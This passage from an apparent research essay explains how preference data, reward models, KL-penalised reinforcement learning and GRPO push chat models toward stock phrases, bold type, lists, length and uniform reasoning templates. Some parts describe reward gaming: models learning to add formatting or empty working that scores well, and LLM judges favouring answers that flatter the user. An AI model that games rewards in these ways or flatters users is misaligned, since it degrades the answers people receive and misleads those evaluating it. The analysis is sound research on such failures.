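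Participants chose the rich version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suspect that participants had come to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, as they may have with "delve". This is plausible, since the annotators who shaped Llama 3.2 worked earlier, but the experiment still provides no direct evidence that raters favoured "nuanced", the word with the largest increase.

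The word counts cannot isolate an effect of reinforcement learning, because Instruct differs from Base in supervised fine-tuning, safety training and tool use as well as in preference tuning, which was done with DPO. Both versions in each pair also came from Instruct, and other habits of that model may accompany the scored words. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried annotators use impressive words as a shortcut for judging quality. The study's attention and speed checks removed the participants most likely to do that, which could have hidden part of the effect.

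*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) extends the approach to news writing. According to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), a verb meaning roughly "emphasise" was among the words GPT-4.1 overused in 24 of the 34 languages. Tastes learned from English preference data may have carried over to other languages, but pretraining or fine-tuning data dominated by English could have the same effect. The Korean study also cites Juzek and Ward as concluding that RLHF is the most likely origin of the overused words, but their evidence does not support so firm a conclusion.

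### "Rather than" in preference data and reward models

Boggia claims that raters reward emphatic contrasts, but acknowledges inferring this from research on single words. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, looked for the reward directly by studying "rather than". The phrase occurred 0.13 times per 1,000 words in computational linguistics papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in papers from 2026. GPT-6-sol used the phrase 2.24 times per 1,000 words when it wrote papers from the titles and abstracts of the 2026 papers.

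They checked four public preference datasets to see whether answers containing a contrast were more likely to win, adjusting for length. The table shows how much higher or lower the odds of winning were for answers with each phrase. The 37% for "rather than" in HelpSteer2 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.37, whose natural logarithm, 0.31, is the phrase's Bradley-Terry coefficient in that dataset.

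| Phrase | HelpSteer2 (people judged) | HelpSteer3 (people judged) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4 judged) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o judged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rather than | +37% | +24% | −1% | +9% |
| instead of | +23% | +31% | −8% | −10% |
| not X but Y | +6% | +25% | −6% | −19% |
| X, not Y | +14% | +35% | +24% | −10% |
| not only … but | +41% | +13% | +39% | +14% |

The human raters favoured "rather than" more than the language-model judges did, so replacing those judges with people might not remove the habit. These are only correlations, and answers with "rather than" may also be more careful or precise.

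A second test comes closer to isolating the phrase. Zamaraeva and colleagues used four open reward models to score 424 sentences from papers, with and without the "rather than" clause. All four models scored the full sentences higher. Much of the gain came from the added length, since a clause of the same length without a contrast produced most of it. But the original still scored 0.26 to 1.13 points higher than this substitute on average. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the original would win about 56% to 76% of comparisons with the substitute. The test used only one substitute per sentence, so part of this advantage may come from the content of the clause. Another limitation is that all four reward models came from one family.

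Two of the researchers also labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which papers they came from. One found 11.5% of the uses in a 2026 sample annoying and the other 8.3%, while both found almost none from 2019 annoying. With length held fixed, three of the four reward models scored the clauses that the first annotator found annoying higher than those the same annotator considered legitimate. The second annotator's labels showed no such difference.

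The two annotators marked 91 and 66 uses as annoying, but agreed on only 19. This disagreement matters for training because one rater's choices will often not reflect another's objections. Repetition also raises the chance that a text annoys someone. If each use independently has an 11.5% chance of annoying a reader, a paper with eight uses has a 62% chance of containing at least one that does. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that pairwise comparisons reward the phrase in a single answer but cannot capture the harm of repeating it. This applies to most of the habits in question, because a rater who sees one heading or one "tapestry" cannot penalise its repetition across many answers.

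The same study also found evidence that a model does not necessarily pick up a phrase that its preference data favours. The Tülu 3 preference data slightly favoured "rather than", with an odds ratio of 1.09, but the phrase did not become more common as Tülu 3 8B went through training. In papers written from the 2026 abstracts, its rate was 0.44 per 1,000 words after supervised fine-tuning, 0.22 after DPO and 0.21 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The sample was small and the papers were short. The developers of the commercial models that use the phrase heavily have not published their preference data.

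### Length, bold type and lists

Formatting is easier to manipulate than wording, because one can often remove it without changing the sentences. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) removed formatting from answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chat models. This produced 200 pairs of answers for each formatting feature, and the answers in each pair differed only in that feature. A judge indifferent to formatting would choose the formatted version 50% of the time.

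| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 87.25% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 77.75% | 75% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% |
| FsfairX 8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias 8B | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% |

All five judges favoured bold type, but they disagreed sharply about emojis. If developers trained different chat models against these judges, bold type would probably become common in all of the models and emojis only in some.

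Zhang and colleagues then tested how little data it takes to create such a bias. They started from preference pairs in UltraFeedback, removed every example containing the feature under test, and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the other was the same answer without one. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data (at most about a hundred pairs), the reward model chose lists 71.5% of the time. At 0.7%, it chose them 77.5% of the time. For bold type, the same 0.7% share raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

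The artificial pairs probably have so much influence because they contain no other difference that could explain the label. In ordinary data, a response with a list also differs in content from the alternative, so the label is weaker evidence of a preference for lists. The experiment therefore measures how sensitive reward models are to format, and real annotators' choices may have less effect per pair.

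Models trained on these scores also showed the bias. Zhang and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct, ranked them with a reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. Bold type and lists became more common even when the reward model had been trained on the cleaned data, and the increase was larger with the biased reward models. Methods that keep generating and scoring new answers during training, including PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, produced a stronger bias than a single round of DPO. Adding bold type raises the score more easily than improving the content does, and a model that keeps generating answers has more chances to be rewarded for it.

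Longer answers also tend to win comparisons. In the votes from Chatbot Arena, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. In comparisons that GPT-4 judged for AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, the averages were 325 and 239. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes much of the measured gain from preference optimisation to length. This suggests that models learn, at least partly, to write longer answers rather than better ones, although longer answers may also contain more useful information.

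### When readers want the list

Reward models and people favour some of the same features. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add one feature at a time, such as length, list structure, jargon or vagueness. They collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature and compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models. The models chose the structured answer nearly 90% of the time and disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs, so people must also have chosen the structured answer in most cases.

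For jargon and vagueness, by contrast, disagreement between reward models and people exceeded 50%. One vague answer says that exercise "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being", instead of making a specific claim about visceral fat and diabetes risk. Reward models often preferred this kind of answer, while people often didn't. Across all the features, the amount of the feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's. Not every preference for style is therefore an error, and raters did not necessarily ask for everything a reward model favours.

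The prompts also matter. For structure, Bharadwaj and colleagues used short, well-formed questions from Chatbot Arena, which often suit a list. A condolence letter with a list would probably lose to one without. The Bradley-Terry formula allows a list to affect the score differently in these two cases, since the score depends on the prompt as well as the answer. The misfits described in the previous section could arise if a reward model learned to favour lists from questions that suit them and did the same for requests that don't.

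In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found signs that reward models favour some words regardless of the question. They had ten reward models score every token in each model's vocabulary, up to about 256,000 tokens, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For one small model built on Google's Gemma 2, the top answers included "LOVE", "felicity", "wonder" and "sonder", a recent coinage for the realisation that strangers have lives as complex as one's own. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, most of the high-scoring answers changed, but a few tokens, including "sonder" and non-committal answers such as "depends", scored well on both questions.

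More frequent words also tended to score higher in all ten models when the question asked for the "best" thing, in eight for the "greatest" and in seven for the "worst". After an adjustment for how positive the words are, the counts were two, five and eight, so much of the effect for the favourable questions arose because pleasant words are common. Christian and colleagues suggest that a bonus for familiar words may contribute to generic output. This idea is related to typicality bias, which is raters' preference for familiar text. Such a bonus would not explain "tapestry" or "palpable", which are rare in human writing, and one-word answers are very different from prose.

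Reward models may also have preferences that no annotator expressed. Developers build them from pretrained language models, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares the top-scoring tokens of reward models built on different base models. At the first saved checkpoint, the Gemma-based model already favoured "sonder" and "Stardust", the Llama-based one "imagination" and "curiosity", and the Qwen-based one "Learning" and "Information". Some of these words still scored near the top at the end of training. When this happens, reinforcement learning can strengthen a preference that began in the reward model's pretraining.

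### Automatic judges and public leaderboards

Language models now do much of the rating, in preference datasets and sometimes during reinforcement learning, as in the chat portion of Olmo 3's final stage. Their preferences overlap with people's but are often stronger. Zhang and colleagues found that both GPT-4 and human voters favoured length, bold type, lists and exclamation marks, and that GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose answers that flattered the user's opinion in about 75% to 85% of cases, while people chose them about half the time. The models' choices also differed from people's on length and vagueness.

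The instructions given to a judge can affect the styles it favours. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, and the average score decided the winner. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format biases there than in datasets with a single overall preference. But a criterion about content can also affect style. Each answering model in UltraFeedback was given a randomly chosen principle, such as being helpful or being honest. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared the answers and found that the honesty instruction raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and of "not X but Y" by 34% compared with the helpfulness instruction, while it lowered the odds of "not only … but" by 32%. These 2023 models were prompted to be honest, so it is unclear whether training for honesty has the same effect.

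Public leaderboards add a commercial reason to please raters. Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and is now simply Arena, asks visitors to vote between two anonymous answers and fits a Bradley-Terry model in which each AI model has a single strength, θ. In 2024 it introduced "style control", which adds the difference in measured style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ · (s_A − s_B))

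Here s contains the length of each answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages, and γ contains the estimated effects of these features on which answer wins. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, γ absorbs the advantage and θ no longer includes it. The aim is to estimate the effect of style and subtract it, whereas a reward model can learn that effect as part of its score. The correction also removes credit for a list that helped the reader, and it cannot remove the effect of features that nobody counted, such as tone.

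Correcting for formatting can noticeably change how models rank. When Zhang and colleagues ranked leading models using a reward model trained to ignore bold type and lists, Llama 3 70B fell three places and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose two.

The best-known case of tuning for such a leaderboard came in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high LMArena rating. The rating, which put the model in second place, belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the released one. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. It also published a sample of the votes, in which the experimental version often gave long, cheerful answers full of emojis. Style control did not originally measure emojis or cheerfulness. When LMArena tested the released version, it ranked about 32nd. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the gap does not measure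 the effect of style alone, but the case does show that a developer had a reason to produce a special version for voters.

### What laboratories optimise for

Nathan Lambert, who has trained such models, argues in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid* that the prose suffers because style is not a leading training objective. Preference training balances helpfulness, clarity, honesty and other aims, most of which are easier to measure than good writing. Companies often pay annotators by the item, which discourages them from spending time on answers that are best read slowly. Developers also train models to stay neutral on sensitive subjects, although the best writing often has a clear opinion. Better prose brings in little money, and no company is willing to give up mathematics or coding ability to get it.

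A laboratory can reward a style without choosing it. If nobody measures prose quality, the model's style is influenced by whatever features happen to accompany the answers raters or reward models prefer.

Lambert adds that aggregate preferences suppress quirks, and the Bradley-Terry formula shows one way this could happen. Suppose half of all raters choose an answer with dry humour 80% of the time, while the other half choose it 20% of the time. Overall it wins half its comparisons, so its reward advantage is zero. A tidy summary that every rater chooses 55% of the time has a reward advantage of 0.20. A single reward model fitted to all the raters would therefore favour the summary but not the humour, even though half the raters have a much stronger preference for the humour. This example assumes that the reward model cannot infer from the prompt which group a rater belongs to.

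Lambert argues from his experience in the field, not from an experiment, and he doesn't claim that users are being cheated. Most people who use ChatGPT want to take in information quickly, and he says literary prose would be worse for most of his own uses. He still finds the usual chat style "a bit cringe", and says many of his colleagues on Olmo think models with lower scores on AlpacaEval or LMArena suit their needs better.

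## Why reinforcement learning concentrates on answers that are already likely

A reward model may score a word or layout only slightly higher than the alternatives, yet the chat model trained on those scores can end up using it almost every time. One reason is that the policy that best meets the training objective can be far more lopsided than the judgements behind the reward. Another is that the usual training updates favour answers the policy already gives often. Both affect per-prompt similarity because they change how narrowly the policy spreads its probability over the possible answers to one prompt, but neither necessarily makes answers to different prompts more alike.

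### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, training maximises the policy's average reward minus β times its divergence from the reference model. Each time the policy gives an answer that is twice as likely as it was under the reference model, the penalty subtracts β × log 2, or about 0.69β, from the reward.

At the optimum, every answer must have the same reward after subtracting this cost. Otherwise, moving a little probability from an answer with a lower net reward to one with a higher net reward would improve the total. So r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] has the same value for every answer y, and solving for π gives

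π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, derive the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. Z disappears when we compare two answers:

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

Raters in Juzek and Ward's experiment preferred model-favoured words 52.4% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.524/0.476), or 0.096, in the Bradley-Terry model. The middle column below gives the rich version's share under the best policy, assuming the reference model writes the rich and plain versions of a text equally often. The outer columns repeat the calculation for 49% and 56%, the ends of the experiment's approximate 95% interval.

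| β | Raters choose it 49% of the time | 52.4% | 56% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 52% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 72% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 31% | 87% | 99% |
| 0.02 | 12% | 99% | over 99.99% |

At a β of 1, the policy uses the rich version exactly as often as raters prefer it, and any smaller β exaggerates the preference. These figures are illustrative, since nobody trained a model on those ratings and a real reward model would also score many other features of the two texts. The outer columns also show that a small β magnifies errors in the preference data as much as real preferences. If the true figure were 49%, the best policy at a β of 0.02 would use the rich version 12% of the time instead of 99%.

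The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two laboratories that both report a β of 0.05 may therefore apply penalties of very different strength.

### When the target itself is narrow

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used this formula to work out whether perfect training would produce a varied policy. They call a policy multimodal if every high-reward answer has a high probability. With common settings, the optimal policy is often not multimodal, so more computing power or a better optimiser would not help.

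If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, the ratio of their final probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in reward. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used β. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. In their simulations, a weak penalty concentrated the policy on the single highest-scoring answer. A strong penalty spread it over more good answers, but also over more bad ones.

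The exponential effect of score differences on the policy's odds matters most when a reward model does the scoring, since it rarely gives two answers the same score. The scores of two condolence letters might differ by 0.1 for reasons no reader would notice, but if the penalty for departing from the original model is weak enough, the best policy would almost always write the higher-scoring one.

Verifiable rewards usually give every correct answer the same score. The reward term in the log-ratio of two correct answers is then zero, so they keep the ratio they had under the reference model, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference model solves a geometry problem by algebra 60% of the time and with a diagram 4% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. If training removes the wrong answers, the best policy keeps the same fifteen-to-one ratio, using algebra about 94% of the time and the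 diagram about 6%.

"Designed to mode collapse" seems too strong a description of this result, because the policy's correct solutions are exactly as varied as the reference model's were. The result counts as collapse only because GX-Chen and colleagues require every good answer to be likely. That is a reasonable goal, but the reference model did not meet it either. In such cases the objective preserves an imbalance from earlier training.

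When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely in the optimum. In one of their examples, the first answer has a reward of 0.75 and is about 6.7 times as likely under the reference model as the second, which has a reward of 1. The two are equally likely in the optimum when β is 0.132. At 0.15 the first is 1.3 times as likely as the second, and at 0.10 the second is 1.8 times as likely as the first. Each has at least a quarter of their combined probability only when β is between about 0.08 and 0.31. A developer who wanted both answers would have to set β within this range, which varies from pair to pair.

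A large enough reward gap can thus make a rare habit common. The previous section estimated that a reward model that could detect only lists would give them a bonus of 0.64. If the reference model used lists in 1% of its answers and nothing else differed, the best policy at a β of 0.1 would use them in 86%. The reference model's probabilities determine the outcome only when rewards are tied or nearly tied.

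GX-Chen and colleagues also found that the optimal policy can be varied or narrow under either type of KL penalty, depending on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. This counts against a popular explanation for the loss of diversity, which blames the usual "reverse" penalty. That penalty averages over the policy's own answers, and textbooks call it mode-seeking, meaning that it settles on one peak of a distribution with several. A "forward" penalty averages over the reference model's answers and has a reputation for covering all the peaks. The researchers point out that these reputations come from fitting simple shapes, such as a single bell curve, to distributions with two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to fit both peaks under either penalty. Their remedy, MARA, therefore changes the rewards rather than the type of penalty.

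The formula does not apply when β is zero, as in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. If one answer has the highest reward, the best policy always gives that answer. If several answers tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is equally good, including giving the same one every time. The answers the model ends up giving then depend on how training proceeds.

### A preference for familiar text

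The reward may itself contain a preference for likely answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a different team from the one that tested bold type and lists, propose that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, as psychologists have found in other settings. They call this typicality bias and measure familiarity by how probable a text is under a base model. The reward is then

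r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

plus noise, where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

The exponent is above 1 whenever α is positive. For equally useful answers, the policy's probabilities are the reference probabilities raised to this power and rescaled, which is also the effect of lowering the temperature. If two jokes have probabilities of 60% and 40%, an exponent of 2 changes them to 69% and 31%, and an exponent of 5 to 88% and 12%. In the geometry example, equal rewards left the imbalance unchanged, but here it grows because raters prefer the more familiar of two equally useful answers.

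To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer's correctness and helpfulness separately. They took 6,874 pairs of answers in which both answers addressed the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the answer with the higher average log-probability per token was also rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 using log-probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. With Llama, an answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had odds of 1.42 to 1 of being judged more helpful, so it would be preferred about 59% of the time.

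Equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may assign higher probability to clearer prose, so part of the estimate could reflect real quality. Zhang and colleagues also tested five other base models on four preference datasets and found that the models assigned higher probability to the preferred answer 54% to 62% of the time. This is weaker evidence about human taste, because they did not match those pairs on correctness and GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one dataset.

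A more serious problem with putting 0.57 into the exponent is that Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, the whole-answer value is 200 times as large, so α has to be divided by 200. At a β of 0.1, this lowers the exponent from 6.7 to 1.03, which would change a 60/40 split only to 60.3/39.7. At a β of 0.001, the exponent would be 3.9. The data therefore support an exponent above 1, but its size depends heavily on β and the answer's length.

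The bias can still be important when answers differ greatly in familiarity. An answer one standard deviation more familiar earns 0.35 more reward. If the reference model wrote conventional and unusual answers equally often, and the conventional ones were one standard deviation more familiar, the best policy at a β of 0.1 would write conventional answers 97% of the time. Among those answers, it would favour the most likely ones only slightly.

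*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that more preference data would not remove typicality bias, because a perfectly estimated reward would still include it. But the bias is a poor explanation for overused words. Llama's post-training made the rare word "nuanced" far more common, whereas a preference for text to which the base model already assigns high probability should generally keep rare words rare. Typicality bias fits better with the river metaphor for time, which may well be the most likely answer before post-training.

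### How an update widens an existing lead

A language model turns a list of numbers called logits, one for each option, into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. This is the softmax function. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the logits according to each option's advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui, Zhang and colleagues show that in the simplest case, where each option has its own logit, one step of the standard policy gradient method changes it by

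step size × probability × advantage

Reinforcement learning concentrates on answers that are already likely because the policy learns only from answers it generates. An answer with a probability of 0.6 is sampled three times as often as one with a probability of 0.2, so it receives three times as many updates.

Suppose a model has three possible answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The first two are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the third is wrong and earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so the advantages are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.8. With a step size of 1, the logits change by +0.12, +0.04 and −0.16. The logit of the more likely correct answer rises three times as much as that of the other correct answer, even though both earn the same reward.

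The new logits give probabilities of about 0.641, 0.197 and 0.162, so the other correct answer has become slightly less likely even though it earned full reward. If updates continue in very small steps, the probabilities change as follows.

| Point in training | Likelier correct answer | Other correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong answer down to 1% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
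| Wrong answer down to 0.1% | 97% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Wrong answer removed, original ratio kept | 75% | 25% | 0% |

With a small β, the KL-regularised optimum would approach the last row. Training without a penalty goes well beyond that point. Progress also slows, and getting from the second row to the third takes roughly eight times as long as getting from the first to the second. As wrong answers disappear, the average reward approaches 1 and the advantage of a correct answer approaches zero, so the gap widens more slowly.

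The more likely option's lead grows only when some other option is worse. If all the options are equally good, each has an advantage of zero and the average update is zero, however unequal their probabilities. For example, if the stylistic choice between opening a solution with "Let's" or "First" makes no difference to whether it is correct, and the model uses no worse opening, the average update favours neither.

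### Sampling noise and clipping

Each update uses only a handful of sampled answers, so chance can change an answer's probability even when the average update is zero. Cui and colleagues drew eight answers per prompt. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 92% of such groups. When it is missing, training can reinforce other correct answers but not this one, so it usually loses a little probability. If it is correct, it may regain that probability when it is sampled, but this happens less often as the answer becomes rarer.

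Sampling noise can also separate two correct answers that start out equally likely. If each has a probability of 40% and wrong answers make up the remaining 20%, one group of eight may contain five examples of the first and two of the second. The first then gets more positive updates and is more likely to appear in the next group. Nothing in the reward corrects this difference. This may be why some runs in Clark and colleagues' toy experiment settled into a habit that the reward had not favoured.

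Clipping, a safeguard in the PPO algorithm and its relatives, also disadvantages rare tokens. These algorithms often make several updates from one batch of rollouts. To prevent large jumps, they compare each token's current probability with its probability when the batch was generated, and stop rewarding further change once the ratio leaves a range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. A rewarded token that starts at 1% is no longer reinforced above 1.2%, while one that starts at 60% can be reinforced until it reaches 72%. The upper limit never applies to a token that starts above about 83%, because 1.2 times its starting probability is more than 100%.

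Both limits are the same in relative terms, but the limit on increases mainly affects tokens whose probability is low enough to rise by 20%. A token that starts at 1% and gains the full 20% from every batch would need 22 batches to pass 50%. A single update can overshoot the limit, and updates to other tokens can also change the probability. The limit has no effect if the developers make only one update per batch, because the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one is exactly 1 when that update is calculated.

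*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the effects of the two limits. Its theoretical analysis uses random rewards, which carry no information about quality, so any consistent change in entropy must come from the algorithm. Limiting how much a token's probability can rise lowers entropy, while limiting how much it can fall raises entropy. This is why some developers widen only the upper limit.

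### Entropy during training

Cui and colleagues combine these changes in the logits into a formula for the policy's entropy. For small steps in the same simple case,

change in entropy ≈ −step size × Cov(log π(a), π(a) × A(a))

where A(a) is the advantage of option a. The covariance is positive when the likelier options also receive the larger increases, and entropy then falls. In the example with three answers, entropy starts at 1.37 bits and the formula predicts a fall of about 0.07 in one step of size 1. If only the second answer were correct, entropy would rise by the same amount, because the reward would favour an answer that is currently unlikely. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), a paper on training agents, gives a short proof that a negative covariance raises entropy. Reinforcement learning does not therefore lower entropy automatically. It does so when the model's likeliest answers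 tend to be its best ones, which is common in a model that is already fairly capable.

Cui and colleagues saw entropy fall in every run without countermeasures. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, with no KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. Performance R closely followed entropy H along the curve R = −a exp(H) + b, where a and b depend on the model and the data. The curve predicts that performance peaks at b − a, when entropy reaches zero.

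The evidence for the covariance explanation is less consistent. Cui and colleagues tracked both sides of their equation while training Qwen2.5-7B, and the two curves had similar shapes. The covariance was positive throughout and higher on easier problems. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports generally weak rank correlations between the covariance and the change in entropy from step to step. It suggests that this is because the theory assumes plain gradient descent, whereas training in practice uses a different optimiser. The two results are compatible if the covariance predicts the direction of the long-term trend but predicts individual steps poorly.

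Entropy can also fall without any loss of good answers. If the policy in the example dropped the wrong answer and kept the other two at 75% and 25%, entropy would fall from 1.37 to 0.81 bits with no change in the balance between correct answers. Entropy tracks performance less reliably than the fitted curve implies. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the resulting 3-billion-parameter model still solved 61% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, and the 7-billion-parameter model solved 71%. Methods that preserved more entropy did not consistently do better. All these measurements come from mathematics and code, so they provide little evidence about the style of a model's essays.

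### Whether collapse is inevitable

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the probability factor in the update makes collapse unavoidable. They consider a policy that chooses directly among outcomes and follows the exact gradient of its expected reward. For any two outcomes i and j with probabilities p and advantages a,

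d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

If an outcome's probability multiplied by its advantage is slightly larger than the same product for other outcomes, it gains probability relative to them, which increases its product further. According to Sinha and colleagues, this feedback continues until one outcome has all the probability, even if several are equally good. They say that entropy bonuses and KL penalties only delay the process, and propose dividing each reward by the outcome's probability to remove probability from the product.

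The test used a small grid in which a program moves about and then stops, earning the most if it stops in one of four equally good regions. The program trained with GRPO, a widely used method that scores each rollout against others for the same prompt, put most of its probability on one region, even though the objective included a term that rewarded entropy. This supports the claim that training can abandon equally good outcomes. However, a grid with four clear targets is very different from prose, where almost no answer occurs twice and the relevant outcomes are broad features such as a layout or an opening.

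Sinha and colleagues claim more than their theorem supports. They write that the argument works even when rewards are equal, but if all outcomes have equal rewards, both advantages are zero and the ratio does not change. The feedback occurs only if there is a worse outcome or noise. They also claim that the result does not depend on the optimisation algorithm, and describe the log-ratio as changing linearly with the difference in reward. That description fits the natural policy gradient, in which each logit changes by step size × advantage, with no probability factor. Under that method, two equally good answers keep their original ratio, so the choice of algorithm does matter, at least in this idealised setting.

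A KL penalty also changes the result, because it adds a second term to the objective besides expected reward. Suppose two correct answers had a ratio of 3 to 1 under the reference model and training has pushed it to 10 to 1. The penalty now makes the likelier answer worth less than the other by β × log(10/3), or about 1.2β. With exact updates, this difference would eventually restore the 3 to 1 ratio, as GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis implies. At a β of 0.1 the difference is 0.12, which is substantial compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. At a β of 0.001 it is 0.0012, which sampling noise could easily overwhelm. Sinha and colleagues are right that the penalty needs careful tuning, but wrong to treat collapse as inevitable whatever its strength.

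Juneja and colleagues claim the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. In their proof, the formula for the optimum multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a positive number. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimum therefore does too. They conclude from this "full support" that the policy cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution.

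The proof is correct but rules out very little, because a softmax with finite logits never assigns a probability of exactly zero, with or without a penalty. Even the policy in the earlier example that gives one answer 97% of the time has full support. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates near the highest-reward answers as the penalty approaches zero. If two answers start out equally likely, then with a β of 0.001 and a reward gap of 0.1, the worse one keeps a positive probability, but it would take more than 10^43 draws to expect to see it once. Even in the much milder case of the 52.4% preference at a β of 0.02, the plain version has a probability of 0.8%, so a user who asked for fifty answers would have about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it.

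## Fixed templates in the reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and this working can become as formulaic as their prose. Raters' tastes cannot fully explain this, because a reward for the final answer does not depend on style or on the working. Such a reward therefore cannot penalise working that has little to do with the problem.

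### What a check of the final answer leaves out

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a word problem about the price of oranges. Three attempts work through the prices and reach the right answer. Three others give the right answer after only stock phrases, such as "Let me identify the key quantities and proceed step by step". The last two are wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, 0.75, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43, so the six correct attempts each get an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong ones get −1.73. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces the stock phrases as strongly as the arithmetic.

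A model can reach a right answer after empty working if the problem is easy enough to solve without any working, or if one routine suits most of the training problems. The reward discourages a routine only to the extent that the routine fails more often than the alternatives. If reasoning from the problem succeeds 80% of the time and the routine succeeds 78%, the true difference in average reward is 0.02. With four attempts of each kind, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.3.

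### One format out of several

The formats a model saw in pretraining are an obvious source of such routines, but this is hard to check because most developers do not publish their pretraining data. For *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) therefore pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on public mathematical text mixed with up to three collections of solved problems. Each TinyGSM solution is a Python function that has a fixed name and begins by repeating the question in a docstring, a note inside the code. OpenMathInstruct1 solutions contain Python code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions are in ordinary prose. Because these formats differ, a simple search can show which collection an answer imitates.

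Zhao and colleagues then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three collections switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format during its first pass through the problems, and its accuracy rose fastest in the same period. Its responses to different problems then shared the same structure, although the arithmetic still differed.

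The format also became more uniform in its details. Zhao and colleagues trained another small model on TinyGSM alone and found that more of its answers copied the question into the docstring and left out other comments as reinforcement learning went on. Even the quotation marks around the docstring became consistent, although either kind works the same way in the code.

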